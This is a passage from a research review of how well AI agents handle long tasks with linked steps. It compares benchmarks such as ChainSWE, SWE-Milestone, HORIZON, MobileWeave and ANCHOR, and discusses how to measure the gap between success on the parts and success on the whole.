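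Lake and Baroni also taught networks the word "jump" only by itself, while showing them other verbs in many combinations. A person who learns that "dax" is a verb immediately understands "dax twice". The networks, however, did very poorly on commands that combined "jump" with other words, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019).

It wasn't clear whether the networks or the test caused the failures. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) presented a new design that did substantially better on SCAN than other networks of its type. The networks and their training had little in common with current language models, so SCAN matters now mainly for its method of checking the parts first and then testing the combination.

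*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied that method to language models. It used questions that join two facts, such as the calling code of the country where a celebrity was born, and also tested each fact separately. The compositionality gap is how often a model gets the joint question wrong when it gets both facts right separately. For GPT-3 the gap was about 40%, and it stayed there as the model got larger, because bigger versions recalled more facts without getting better at joining them. The product baseline predicts hardly any of these errors, since the model has already answered both parts correctly. The gap narrowed when the model first wrote out and answered the intermediate question.

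In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested problems with many steps instead of two. They drew each calculation as a graph linking every intermediate result to the results it depends on. GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications right when both numbers had three digits, and almost none when they had four. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models were often matching pieces of calculations from their training data instead of applying a general method. But longer numbers require both more steps in total and longer chains of dependent steps, so multiplication alone can't show which of the two causes the errors.

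### Scale, reasoning and reinforcement learning

The running-total test that Sinha and colleagues gave to newer models is also a test of composition. Each step combines two simple operations, looking up a word's number and adding it to the total, and the models were much more accurate at either operation alone than at both together.

When the record of their earlier answers contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect even at turn 100. Making models this large kept the length of the conversation from hurting their accuracy, but errors in the record still did.

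Reasoning greatly increased how much a model could do in one go. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four additions, while R1, the version trained to reason, managed more than 100. Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps also helped, but earlier errors still caused later ones. Asking the model to check its answers didn't completely prevent this either. Only the Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, avoided the problem.

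Reinforcement learning may not be the only reason the Qwen3 models were less sensitive to past errors. They also worked without their earlier reasoning in view and didn't look back at their old answers. When Sinha and colleagues removed the earlier turns from an ordinary model's record, its sensitivity to past errors shrank too, so the benefit may come partly from ignoring the past. That works for a running total, where the model needs only the latest figure, but in programming, earlier changes remain in the code and affect later work even if the programmer ignores them.

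### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a number for how far the whole falls short of its parts, which they call the horizon residual:

residual = ln(predicted success / observed success)

The prediction comes from running the same agent on each stage separately, with the earlier stages already done, and multiplying the success rates. In the example of four repairs with an 80% success rate each, the prediction is 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual, which is the natural log of the predicted rate divided by the actual rate, is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or 1.41. A residual of zero means the parts predict the whole exactly. A negative residual means the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it learns something during the first repair that helps with the rest.

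Logarithms turn the product of the stages into a sum, so each stage contributes its own share of the residual. Peng and colleagues suggest possible shares of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs. Converted back into success rates, they look like this:

| Repair | Success from a clean start | Success in the full run, if earlier repairs worked | Share of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
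| Second | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Third | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The third repair might fail because of a problem that the agent introduced during the first repair and the tests didn't catch until the third. An engineer would still look at the third repair first.

Measuring the residual takes many runs. With 50 runs of each repair and 50 of the whole job, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula for the uncertainty gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.3 around the 1.41. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the whole job, which would succeed only five times at a 10% success rate. Poor tests add more error. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which reviewers disagreed with tests inherited from old code changes 32.4% of the time, against 1.4% for tests that people had written for the purpose. Errors at the higher rate could easily hide a small residual.

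The result also depends on what the tester gives the agent at the start of each stage. Someone who tests "find the bug" and "fix the bug" separately has to tell the agent where the bug is before the second test, but in a full run the agent has to work from its own diagnosis. A clean restart may also remove useful notes along with the distractions, and separate runs may allow more total time than one long run. Peng and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable ways of dividing the task and trusting the result only if the residual has the same sign in all of them.

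A residual doesn't show the cause of a shortfall either. Finding the cause takes further experiments, such as rerunning the job with a cleared history. None of the benchmarks that Peng and colleagues reviewed, including the two described next, follows the whole procedure.

### Bugs fixed on top of earlier fixes

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing the data needed to calculate a residual. It contains 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains have three bugs, and the bugs in a chain share some files, functions or classes. In one version of the test, the agent starts each bug from code with the developers' correct fixes for the earlier bugs. In another, it starts from code with its own earlier fixes, whether or not they were correct.

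Across seven models and three ways of managing the conversation, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from correct code and 36.5% from their own. All 21 combinations did worse on their own code. GPT-5.5's results show where the loss occurs:

| GPT-5.5 starts from | First bug fixed | Second bug fixed | Third bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Its own code | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

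The first bug is the same in both versions, and so is the success rate on it. The state of the code made the later bugs hard. They aren't harder in themselves, since GPT-5.5 did better on them than on the first bug when it had correct code to work with.

The share of chains in which agents fixed every bug fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%, which weakens what so far looks like strong evidence that the parts don't predict the whole. Jin and colleagues treat this figure as less informative because one missed bug fails a whole chain, but it is the figure that matters to someone who needs the whole chain done.

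It also allows a rough estimate of the residual, which Jin and colleagues don't calculate. In the version with correct code, each run was separate and started from the state that success on the earlier bugs should leave, so the share of chains in which all those runs passed is a fair prediction for the full job. The residual is ln(20.0 / 17.0), or 0.16, far below the 1.41 in the invented example. Seventeen of the 21 combinations did worse on whole chains with their own code, two did better and two did equally well.

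The two results are consistent because most of the harm a missed bug does to later fixes occurs in chains that the agent has already failed. For example, when GPT-5.5 had fixed the first two bugs, it fixed the third at least half the time. When it had missed one of those, it fixed the third at most 13% of the time, although it fixed at least 60% of the same third bugs when it started from correct code.

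How much carried-over state matters thus depends on what counts as success. In this test, the separate success rates were a good guide to how often the agent would fix every bug, but they greatly overestimated how many bugs it would fix overall. Someone who wants as many bugs fixed as possible would therefore benefit from checking each fix before letting the agent continue.

Multiplying average success rates would have predicted the whole less reliably. The cube of 58.9% is 20.4%, which is almost exactly right only by luck. When GPT-5.5 kept its full working history, it fixed 69.1% of bugs starting from correct code, which predicts success on 33% of three-bug chains, but its separate runs all passed on 26%. For GPT-5.4-mini with separate helpers for viewing and editing files, the same calculation predicts 5%, but the real figure was 10%. Some chains are easier than others, which raises the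 real figure. Jin and colleagues also kept only chains in which another model had fixed more than half the bugs starting from correct code, which lowers the figure by leaving many chains with two bugs that a model can fix and one that it can't.

When one earlier mistake could be traced to a shared file, omissions outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one. In one chain, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. It then edited the right file correctly for the next bug, but the test failed because it had left out the other changes earlier. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some tests depend on details that no earlier bug report mentioned, so a small share of the failures may have been unavoidable.

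Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 (48%) were on bugs that the same model had fixed when starting from correct code. This count is less reliable than the averages because an agent that fixed a bug once from correct code might have failed on another try from the same code. In 40% of the 318 cases, the agent's new edit broke something that had been working, and in another 34% it produced no usable change.

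Keeping the whole conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference on average (36.9% of bugs fixed, against 36.5% when each bug began with a fresh conversation). GPT-5.5 was the exception, improving from 42.2% to 46.8%. The small average difference fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that past errors in the conversation didn't make models trained to reason perform worse. In ChainSWE the errors are in the code, so they remain whether or not the conversation is kept.

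Shortening an agent's history while it worked on a bug seemed to hurt its performance. The loss from working on its own code was 33% for an agent that kept its full history and 40% for one that replaced older parts with a summary. Peng and colleagues mention a larger difference on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very large software projects, where none of the 71 runs that compressed their history passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. But agents compress their history when a run gets long, and long runs are often failing already. Jin and colleagues' smaller difference is better evidence because they chose in advance whether the agent would summarize its history.

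### Milestones in a growing program

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap. They divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of changes that together add or rework a feature. A graph with 109 links records the dependencies between milestones. An agent receives each milestone after submitting the ones before it, and works on the same code throughout.

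Agents scored above 80% when they attempted each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code. When they worked through the milestones in sequence, building on their own code, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%.

It is tempting to put 80 and 38 into the formula for the residual, but neither is a success rate. Deng and colleagues give partial credit, which combines two shares. Recall is the share of the new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision is, roughly, the share of the tests it affected that it fixed rather than broke. With F for tests fixed and B for tests broken,

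precision = (F + 1) / (F + B + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A typical milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones that should keep passing. An agent that passes 14 of the 17 and breaks nothing scores 90%, though it hasn't finished the milestone. One that passes all 17 but breaks 50 old tests scores 42%. If success means passing every test, the best agent, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 13.37% of milestones in the continuous version.

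Even if the 80% were a success rate, both it and the 38% would be rates for a single milestone, whereas the residual compares predicted and observed success on the whole job. The projects average 14 milestones, and an agent with an 80% chance of completing each one would complete all 14 only 4% of the time, even if its earlier work never harmed its later work.

Peng and colleagues add that the separate results would have to be multiplied along the paths of the dependency graph, and that this graph may not show what each milestone needs. Deng and colleagues inferred most of its links from which lines of code later changes touched. An agent that solved an early milestone in another valid way might not need the same links. Its code might also be incompatible with the starting point the developers left for the next milestone, in which case the stages tested separately could never occur in one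 run.

To get a residual, a tester would have to record how often an agent fully completes each milestone from a compatible starting point, multiply those rates within each project, and compare the result with how often the agent completes the whole project. Current agents would probably complete no whole projects, so the residual would be undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero before taking a logarithm. Testing shorter stretches of three or four milestones would be more practical.

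The gap still helps explain what goes wrong. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate as the work progressed, but the precision part of their scores leveled off. The agents seem to remain able to do the next part but become less able to keep earlier parts working. Inherited failures made up a growing share of Claude Opus 4.6's errors in later milestones, and a test that stays broken can lower the score at each milestone. A large drop in the average score may therefore come from relatively few original mistakes.

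Carried-over work also helped. For much of the first half of a project, four of the agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than when they did the same milestones separately, because they had already worked with the code. The advantage disappeared later as they spent more time on repairs.

Scores were also lower for milestones that came later in the sequence and for those deeper in the dependency graph. This pattern is consistent with dependencies causing the failures, but also with unrelated errors building up in the code over time, because deep milestones necessarily come late. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare milestones that come equally late, some that depend on many earlier milestones and some that depend on none.

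### Adding depth or breadth

A more controlled approach is to start with a short task and lengthen it. Wang, Bai and colleagues did this in HORIZON, a set of more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measure a task's length by its intrinsic horizon, the fewest actions a perfect agent would need.

They lengthen tasks in two ways. **Depth extension** inserts necessary steps between the existing ones, such as a check of who may edit a file before the agent changes it. **Breadth extension** joins several independent tasks into one. The intrinsic horizon of the joined task is the sum of the separate ones plus an allowance for coordination:

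H = H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₛ + ε

The allowance ε is there because tasks that start out independent can interfere with each other once they share a room or a screen, so adding breadth can create constraints between them. For example, a robot that has to stack some cubes and then line up a sphere should check that it hasn't knocked over the stack.

Wang, Bai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. In all four settings, success held up or fell slowly for the first extensions and then dropped sharply. A constant chance of failure per subtask wouldn't produce this pattern. An agent with a 90% success rate on each subtask would go from 90% to 81%, 73% and 66%, losing a little less each time. The later extensions must therefore do more damage than the early ones. The cause could be memory or interference, or the later subtasks could be harder, since an extension doesn't always add the same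 number of actions.

HORIZON doesn't yet show whether depth is worse than breadth, because Wang, Bai and colleagues consider depth better suited to operating systems and databases, and breadth to websites and robots. Success collapsed earliest on websites and fell steeply for robots, but held up longer on operating systems and databases. Breadth may not be the cause of this difference, which is the opposite of what the case for linkage predicts. Moving a robot arm differs from querying a database in many other ways, and one extension in breadth adds a whole task, while one in depth may add a single check. A fair test would lengthen the same tasks in depth and in breadth by the same number of actions.

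A language model classified the causes of failure, and its labels agreed well with a human reviewer's on 40 runs. Planning errors, lost information and forgotten constraints accounted for a substantial share of failures. The labels describe what went wrong in a failed run, but they can't show that the same run would have succeeded with a better memory.

### Training on linked tasks

*MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between linked and unlinked versions of the same work. In its tasks, agents operate phone apps in a simulator. A small program defines each task, so the task's dependencies are known exactly. A link can carry a value, as when the agent copies a meeting's remarks into a note, or an object, as when the agent has to pin the note it has just created.

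The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on single tasks only, then ran it eight times on each task. They counted a task as mastered if the model succeeded at least six times. They then tested the model on 253 combined tasks whose parts it had all mastered, and it succeeded 71.3% of the time. The product baseline would predict about the same rate for two parts with success rates of 84% or 85% each, so the average doesn't suggest that combining tasks caused extra failures.

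But the average combines two very different groups. On 211 of the combined tasks, the agent succeeded 83.7% of the time. On each of the other 42, it succeeded at most twice in eight attempts, and its overall success rate was 9.2%. It never completed 23 of them, which bad luck can't explain. If each part of a two-part task succeeds 75% of the time, the lowest rate that counts as mastery, the agent should complete the whole 56% of the time and fail all eight attempts on only about one task in 750. Success on the parts therefore predicted the average well but was nearly useless for predicting results on these 42 tasks.

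He and colleagues then gave the agent 200 more examples of combined tasks, none of which shared a part with the 253 test tasks. In one version, the parts of each example were linked. The other version kept the same parts and apps but removed the links, so the agent had several separate goals.

| Training | The 42 difficult combinations | The other 211 |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks only | 9.2% | 83.7% |
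| Plus 200 combinations without links | 40.8% | 88.9% |
| Plus 200 combinations with links | 60.1% | 92.1% |

Some of the rise from 9.2% would probably have happened without any training. He and colleagues picked the 42 tasks because the agent had done badly on them, and some of those bad results must have been due to chance. That can't explain the 19-point difference between the two kinds of extra training, since both versions were tested on the same 42 tasks.

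The failures changed in a telling way. These are the counts from 336 runs, eight for each of the 42 tasks:

| What went wrong | Single tasks only | Combinations without links | Combinations with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a subgoal | 60 | 12 | 13 |
| Acted on the wrong object | 75 | 60 | 30 |
| Carried over the wrong value | 38 | 33 | 20 |
| Finished one subgoal but never reached the next | 126 | 86 | 69 |

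Practice with several goals was enough to stop the agent from forgetting one, whether or not the goals were linked. But errors where the agent acted on the wrong object fell by a fifth after training on unlinked goals and by more than half after training on linked ones. An agent that has only practiced single tasks tends to apply the next step to whatever is on the screen.

This is good evidence that handling dependencies is a separate skill, and that an agent can lack it while doing every part well. It also means the penalty for linked tasks isn't fixed. Two agents that do equally well on the parts could differ greatly on the whole because of what they practiced, and neither the number of constraints nor the shape of the links would predict the difference.

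The experiment tested only a small model, and training consisted of copying a stronger model's successful runs, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do. The agent had also trained on the single tasks it mastered, so its success on them may overstate its ability on the parts. The links run in only one direction, so the results apply to dependencies, not to constraints that interact.

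Agents did best when linked training was combined with training on single tasks. With 600 training examples in total, agents trained on an even mix completed 38.0% of a separate set of phone tasks, compared with 33.5% for those trained only on single tasks and 33.8% for those trained only on combinations. On the 42 difficult combinations, about half of the failures that remained after linked training were still runs in which the agent finished one subgoal and never got to the next.

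## Whether dependencies can be counted in real tasks

The tests with linked phone tasks and travel bookings worked because their designers had created the links. Ordinary tasks don't come with a dependency graph, so someone has to construct one. In 2026, researchers tried doing this from four sources, which were the record of an agent's run, the wording of the instructions, the finished solution and an expert's knowledge of the job.

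### Links in the records of agents at work

In the most direct test, *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) recovered dependencies from records of 3,114 past runs in six collections: two of database work, three of software repair and one of web browsing. A step can run in order and still fail because something it relied on has changed. For example, if a price changes after a booking agent reads it but before the agent confirms the seat, the booking is wrong. Logs list what an agent did at each step but not which earlier steps it relied on, so Zhao built a graph linking steps that used the same resource. If an agent edits a file that it last opened nine steps earlier, the graph links those two steps.

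Zhao reduced each graph to four numbers, all adjusted for the length of the run: how many links it had, how long its longest chain was, how much of the run relied directly on a single step, and how much of the run a single step relied on. Zhao tested whether these numbers helped to predict failure when the predictor already had the size of the run (its steps, tool calls, decisions and agents). Success was measured by AUC, which is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

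The links helped predict failure in three collections. In the other three, where run size already predicted failure fairly well, they added nothing or made the score slightly worse.

Even where the links helped, false links might have helped as much. To check, Zhao built several false graphs of each run and gave the predictor those instead:

| Links used | tau-bench (databases) | SWE-agent (software) | SWE-Gym (software) |
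|---|---|---|---|
| None, only run size | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.663 |
| Real links | 0.665 | 0.713 | 0.804 |
| Same number for each step, attached to different earlier steps | 0.654 | 0.710 | 0.811 |
| Same total, placed at random | 0.614 | 0.698 | 0.814 |
| Every step linked to the one before | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.827 |

Before running the comparison, Zhao predicted that the real links would beat rewired links that kept the same number of links for each step. After Zhao corrected for multiple comparisons, the real links did not beat the rewired ones in any of the six collections.

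On the software runs from SWE-agent, the total number of links accounts for most of the gain. On tau-bench the total doesn't help, but the number of links at each step accounts for about three quarters of the gain. These results favor number over arrangement, though the number at each step depends partly on arrangement. Two runs with 20 links each could differ greatly if one had them all at a single step. The test could also have missed some effects of arrangement, because rewiring can't change two of the four numbers the predictor used.

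Each of the three gains also fails at least one check. The 660 tau-bench runs cover only 165 tasks, and when Zhao resampled tasks instead of runs, the gain could not be distinguished from zero. The SWE-agent runs cover 35 tasks. When Zhao kept all runs of a task together, so that the predictor was tested only on tasks absent from its training data, a gain of 0.085 became a loss of 0.011. SWE-Gym's gain held up under resampling but disappeared when the predictor could use run length more flexibly. That explains why a chain that ignores the log did best there, since the only information it gives the predictor is the length of the run.

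The best evidence that links carry extra information comes from training the predictor on five collections and testing it on the sixth. A predictor using only run size did worse than guessing on tau-bench (0.436) and SWE-Gym (0.359), because the relation between run size and failure differed there. Adding the links raised the scores to 0.553 and 0.590, but this result was weaker with other kinds of predictor. The real links beat the rewired ones by the most on SWE-Gym, and that lead reversed when Zhao removed the other software collections from the training data.

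A more basic problem is that these graphs describe what the agent did rather than the task itself. An agent that gets stuck may open the same file ten times, and each visit adds a link, so a high link count could be a result of failure rather than a cause. A link also shows only that two steps touched the same thing, not that one needed the other. Alternatively, every step could be counted as depending on every earlier one, since the model can see its whole history. A run of 30 steps would then always have 435 links, and the link count would add no information beyond the number of steps.

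### Linked instructions

Evaluators can draw a dependency graph from the instructions before the agent starts. *ANCHOR* has 358 coding tasks with 2,836 constraints, or about eight per task. Most are about how the agent should work, such as which files it may change or which tests it must run. Some constraints are linked in groups where all of them must hold, one must come before another, or one takes priority if they conflict.

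The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, satisfied 70.1% of individual constraints but passed every check in only 19.0% of tasks. If each task had eight equally hard constraints and failures were independent, the agent would have satisfied all eight about 6% of the time. Failures cluster in some tasks and are absent from others, as in the experiments on single requests.

Full compliance fell as the graphs grew. The paper measures size by a "load" that adds up linked constraints and the links between them. Seven models ran under two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions:

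| Scaffold | Full compliance, load 8–16 | Full compliance, load 29–46 |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| OpenCode | 11.2% | 4.2% |

A longer checklist would lower the success rate even if no constraint affected any other, so this fall does not by itself show linkage. Load roughly triples between the two columns. If the number of checks only doubled and failures were independent, Cline's success rate would drop from 9.4% to 0.9%, well below the actual 2.7%. The fall can therefore be explained without an extra penalty for links. There could still be one, because each figure averages seven models and the strongest may keep the average up on the hardest tasks.

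The paper gives the same reason for caution, noting that graph size, link type and task difficulty vary together and that separating them would require comparing tasks with equal numbers of constraints.

Comparing results within groups gives slightly more direct evidence about dependencies. Agents satisfied individual constraints about as often in groups of five as in groups of two, but they satisfied the relation that joined a group less often when it had more links. That rate fell from 54.3% with one link to 44.0% with four under Cline, and from 53.3% to 40.1% under OpenCode. The agents could apparently still satisfy the separate constraints but had more trouble coordinating them.

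The type of relation mattered about as much as the number of relations. Agents satisfied 58.1% of relations that required several constraints to hold together, but only 46.7% of those that required a particular order. The true gap may be larger, because the AI judge that scored many of these relations sometimes accepted the right actions in the wrong order. A count that treats all relations alike would miss this difference.

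Adding the constraints hardly changed how often agents solved the underlying coding problem (an average rise of 0.7 percentage points across 14 combinations of model and scaffold). An agent can fix a bug while ignoring half of its instructions, so this result doesn't show whether the constraints were easy to follow while solving the problem.

### What a finished solution reveals

For software, the developers' own fix is another source of information. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) tried to predict one agent's results on 45,769 repair tasks from 54 properties of the fix, the project and the wording of the request. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder, had attempted each task about five times.

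Their best model had an AUC of 0.863 for predicting whether the agent would solve a task at least once, and explained 41% of the variation in its pass rates. Almost all of this came from the fix and the project:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 0.599 |
| Project | 0.839 |
| Fix | 0.846 |
| Fix and project | 0.861 |
| All three | 0.863 |

The three most useful properties for predicting success were the number of lines the fix deleted, the number of separate blocks of code it changed, and the average distance between those blocks. Success became less likely as each increased. The number of top-level folders in the project was the next most useful. The wording of the request mattered mainly for tasks of medium difficulty.

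The number of distant blocks an agent must edit is closer to a measure of the amount of work than of dependency. An agent that has to edit six distant places must find them all and keep them consistent, but a hundred unrelated renames would also change many distant blocks. Al-Haque and Johnson didn't record whether one edit relied on another. They show that the structure of a solution can predict an agent's results without anyone timing a person, though they didn't test whether it predicts them better than human completion time does.

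The figure for the project may also be too high. Al-Haque and Johnson divided their data by task, so the same project could supply tasks for both training and testing. The model was given 14 facts about each project, so it could partly have learned to recognize projects in which this agent usually did well. A fairer test would use more than one agent and projects that were not in the training data.

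Developers' fixes rarely show what depends on what, but an expert who writes a task can draw its dependency graph directly. Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues (2026) did this for 205 financial risk problems in *RiskReason*. In a simple case, a bank has $50 million in assets that count toward a safety rule and expects to pay out $45 million, so it has 111% of what it needs. If a downgrade disqualifies $8 million of the assets, coverage drops to 93%, and a model that doesn't update the asset total reaches the wrong decision even though its arithmetic is correct.

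The researchers gave the problems to 11 models, which answered without tools. They compared the results on 175 of the problems with each graph's dependency depth (measured along its longest path) and number of outputs (the final results the problem asks for). Depth had no clear association with success, though its p-value of about 0.06 was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each doubling of the number of outputs roughly halved the odds of a fully correct answer.

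The second result is close to what a count of constraints would predict. Halving the odds lowers a 65% success rate to about 48%. Under p^k, doubling k squares the success rate, which lowers it to 42%. Yousefi and colleagues warn that more outputs automatically mean more chances to fail, since a model had to get everything right to pass. That is a reason not to attribute the lower success rate to the graph's complexity, but the argument for counting constraints is that tasks become hard in exactly this way.

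The other 30 problems join several financial rules into longer sequences. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 93.3% of these and 89.7% of the ordinary ones, and GPT-6 Astra also did slightly better on the long sequences. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, an older, smaller model, solved 49.7% of the ordinary problems but only 16.7% of the long sequences. The two sets aren't matched, and 30 problems is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that long dependencies may be a serious obstacle for weak models and a minor one for the strongest. If so, a difficulty scale based on dependency depth would need recalibrating as models improve.

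### Where a task can be split

Links also determine whether several agents can share a task. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew a link between two steps if removing the result of the earlier one would make later work fail or need repeating. They looked for bridges, which are links whose removal would split the graph into separate pieces. All six links in the chain of seven meetings are bridges, but none of the six links in the ring of six meetings is. An agent can hand over the work on one side of a bridge to a subagent, a helper with its own history, and pass along only one result.

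They plotted the links for two example runs. In a command-line task from Terminal-Bench, many steps relied on results from much earlier. In an everyday task from AgentIF-OneDay, most steps relied only on the one or two before. Subagents helped with one kind of work and hurt with the other, as these scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro show:

| Benchmark | One agent | Three existing subagent methods | Subagents only at predicted bridges |
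|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (writing software) | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research) | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

The pattern was similar with GPT-5.6 Luna, and it fits the idea that the arrangement of links matters in practice, at least for deciding how to organize the work. But software and research differ in many other ways. Yuan and colleagues also report a count of bridges only for AgentIF-OneDay. Its tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, and cutting them would split a task into nearly four pieces. A limit of four agents gave the best score there, but it was also best for Deep Research Bench II, so four may simply be a good number of agents.

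Leaving one dependency out of a plan barely changes the total count, but it can ruin the plan. In one failure, several agents had to compile the video game *Doom* for a simulated processor. The agent that configured the compiler needed to know how the simulator arranged its memory, but the plan left out that dependency. That agent kept changing settings that weren't the problem while another kept rebuilding and testing the game.

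### Who decides what counts as one constraint

The main objection to counting dependencies is that the count depends on who divides the task and how finely. Someone could count a request to change only the encryption folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a test before reporting back as one instruction, three constraints, or five if each "before" counts separately. The studies above face the same problem. Yousefi and colleagues sometimes drew a repeated calculation as one point in the graph instead of one for each repetition. Zhao needed three rules for linking steps because the logs recorded different things. The rule for tau-bench linked every important database change to every earlier lookup, whether or not the agent had used that lookup.

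Some of this disagreement is harmless. If everybody split every constraint in two, all the counts would double but the ranking of tasks would stay the same, just as it would if METR reported seconds instead of minutes. The counts become misleading when people divide some tasks more finely than others. The second half of a benchmark could then appear harder than the first only because a more meticulous person wrote it.

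Timing people has a similar weakness, since METR's contractors took far longer than regular maintainers to make the same fixes. METR deals with this by specifying who is timed, and a constraint scale could specify who counts the constraints and by what rules.

A threefold error would do more harm to a constraint count than to a measure of task duration. METR's human times run from about three seconds to many hours, a range of roughly 10,000 to one, so a task that is off by a factor of three still lands in about the right place. Most of the constraint counts in this report run from one to a few dozen, so if one person finds 6 constraints in a task and another finds 18, their disagreement could cover much of the scale.

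Nobody in these studies measured how large such disagreements are. Five engineers who checked the constraints in 50 of ANCHOR's tasks agreed at least 92% of the time on whether each was feasible, realistic and consistent with the project. But they were judging an existing list, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have written lists of the same length. This would be easy to test by having several people independently count the constraints in the same hundred tasks.

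For long tasks, counting constraints probably takes less labor than timing people. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a 40-hour task could take 160 hours of skilled labor and still not produce a usable timing. Someone counting constraints has to understand the task and perhaps read a solution, but doesn't have to do the work four times.

To limit the arbitrariness, Peng and colleagues suggest that experts write or review the division into stages and that testers publish it with the benchmark. An AI model may help divide the task as long as somebody runs an actual check for each stage. The same principle could apply to constraints, with each one counted separately only if a check can fail on it while everything else passes. By that rule, the request about the encryption folder has at least three constraints, since an agent could edit the wrong folder, skip reproducing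 the bug or forget the test, and make any one of these mistakes while getting everything else right.

Automatic measures, such as the number of code blocks a fix changes, avoid the disagreement because everyone who runs them gets the same result. But the result describes only one fix, and another programmer might solve the same problem by changing half as many blocks.

### Building a scale from constraint counts

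METR's method doesn't require human time in principle. Nguyen and Fithian describe a general recipe that they call capability anchoring. It works with any number that someone can attach to a task. With constraint counts it would go like this:

1. Run many agents on many tasks, and infer each task's latent difficulty and each agent's ability from which agents pass which tasks.
2. Fit a curve that predicts latent difficulty from the number of constraints.
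3. For each agent, find the difficulty at which it has an even chance of success, and read off the corresponding number of constraints.

Suppose the curve predicts difficulties of 2, 3 and 4 for tasks with 4, 8 and 16 constraints. An agent with an even chance of completing a task of difficulty 3.5 would have a "constraint horizon" of about 11 constraints. These numbers are invented, since nobody has yet published such a scale for agents.

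The third step works only if difficulty keeps rising with the count. In random 3-SAT problems, adding clauses beyond a certain point makes the search easier, and fixing the date of a trip made it easier to book. If tasks with 10 constraints and tasks with 40 are equally hard, an agent would have two horizons, one at each count. The curve would also need to separate kinds of constraint, because including 12 keywords is very different from meeting 12 exact requirements on length and structure.

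Nguyen and Fithian also ask whether one number for difficulty and one for ability are enough. In *RiskReason*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus each solved 92 of the 205 problems, including 28 that the other failed. Any single scale, whatever its units, would place the two models at nearly the same point despite these differences.

A good first trial would use METR's existing tasks. Agents have already been tested on them, so people with access to the tasks would only need to count the constraints in each one. They could then predict the difficulty of unseen tasks from human time, from the constraint count and from both together. The most informative tasks would be those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, because their difficulty varies a lot but human time hardly predicts it. Constraint counts have the best chance of improving on human time in this range, so it would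 count heavily against the scale if they didn't predict difficulty there either.

### A test that varies only the depth

Existing tasks can show whether a count is useful, but they can't show whether dependencies cause failures, because deep tasks tend to have harder stages. Peng and colleagues propose building four kinds of coding task to separate the two:

| | Easier stages | Harder stages |
|---|---|---|
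| **Shallow** | Independent repairs, with tests that point to the fault | Independent repairs, with ambiguous failures or security requirements |
| **Deep** | A step-by-step migration with good checks along the way | A migration across several modules, with little feedback and difficult recovery |

The shallow and deep tasks in each pair should have the same number of stages, and the agent should have the same success rate on each stage when it starts from correct earlier work. Researchers have to measure that rate, since a stage that looks easy to a person may be hard for the agent.

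Suppose the shallow and deep versions of a task each have four stages, and the agent passes each stage 90% of the time when that stage is tested alone. The product baseline for both versions is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the agent completes 66% of the shallow tasks and 50% of the deep ones, the number of stages isn't enough to measure difficulty. If it completes both equally often, dependency depth adds no difficulty, and a scale that gives deep tasks a higher score is wrong. Telling 66% from 50% reliably would take about 150 independent runs of each version. Because agents tend to pass or fail the same task every time, those runs should cover many different tasks.

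Independent repairs have no links, so this comparison changes both the number of links and the depth. Another comparison could hold the number of links constant, much as Zhao's rewired graphs did. In the schema change, each stage after the first relies on the stage just before it. In a different job, three separate programs might each rely directly on the new schema and not on one another. Both jobs have four stages and three links, and every stage after the first relies on exactly one earlier stage, but the depth is four in the schema change and two in the other job.

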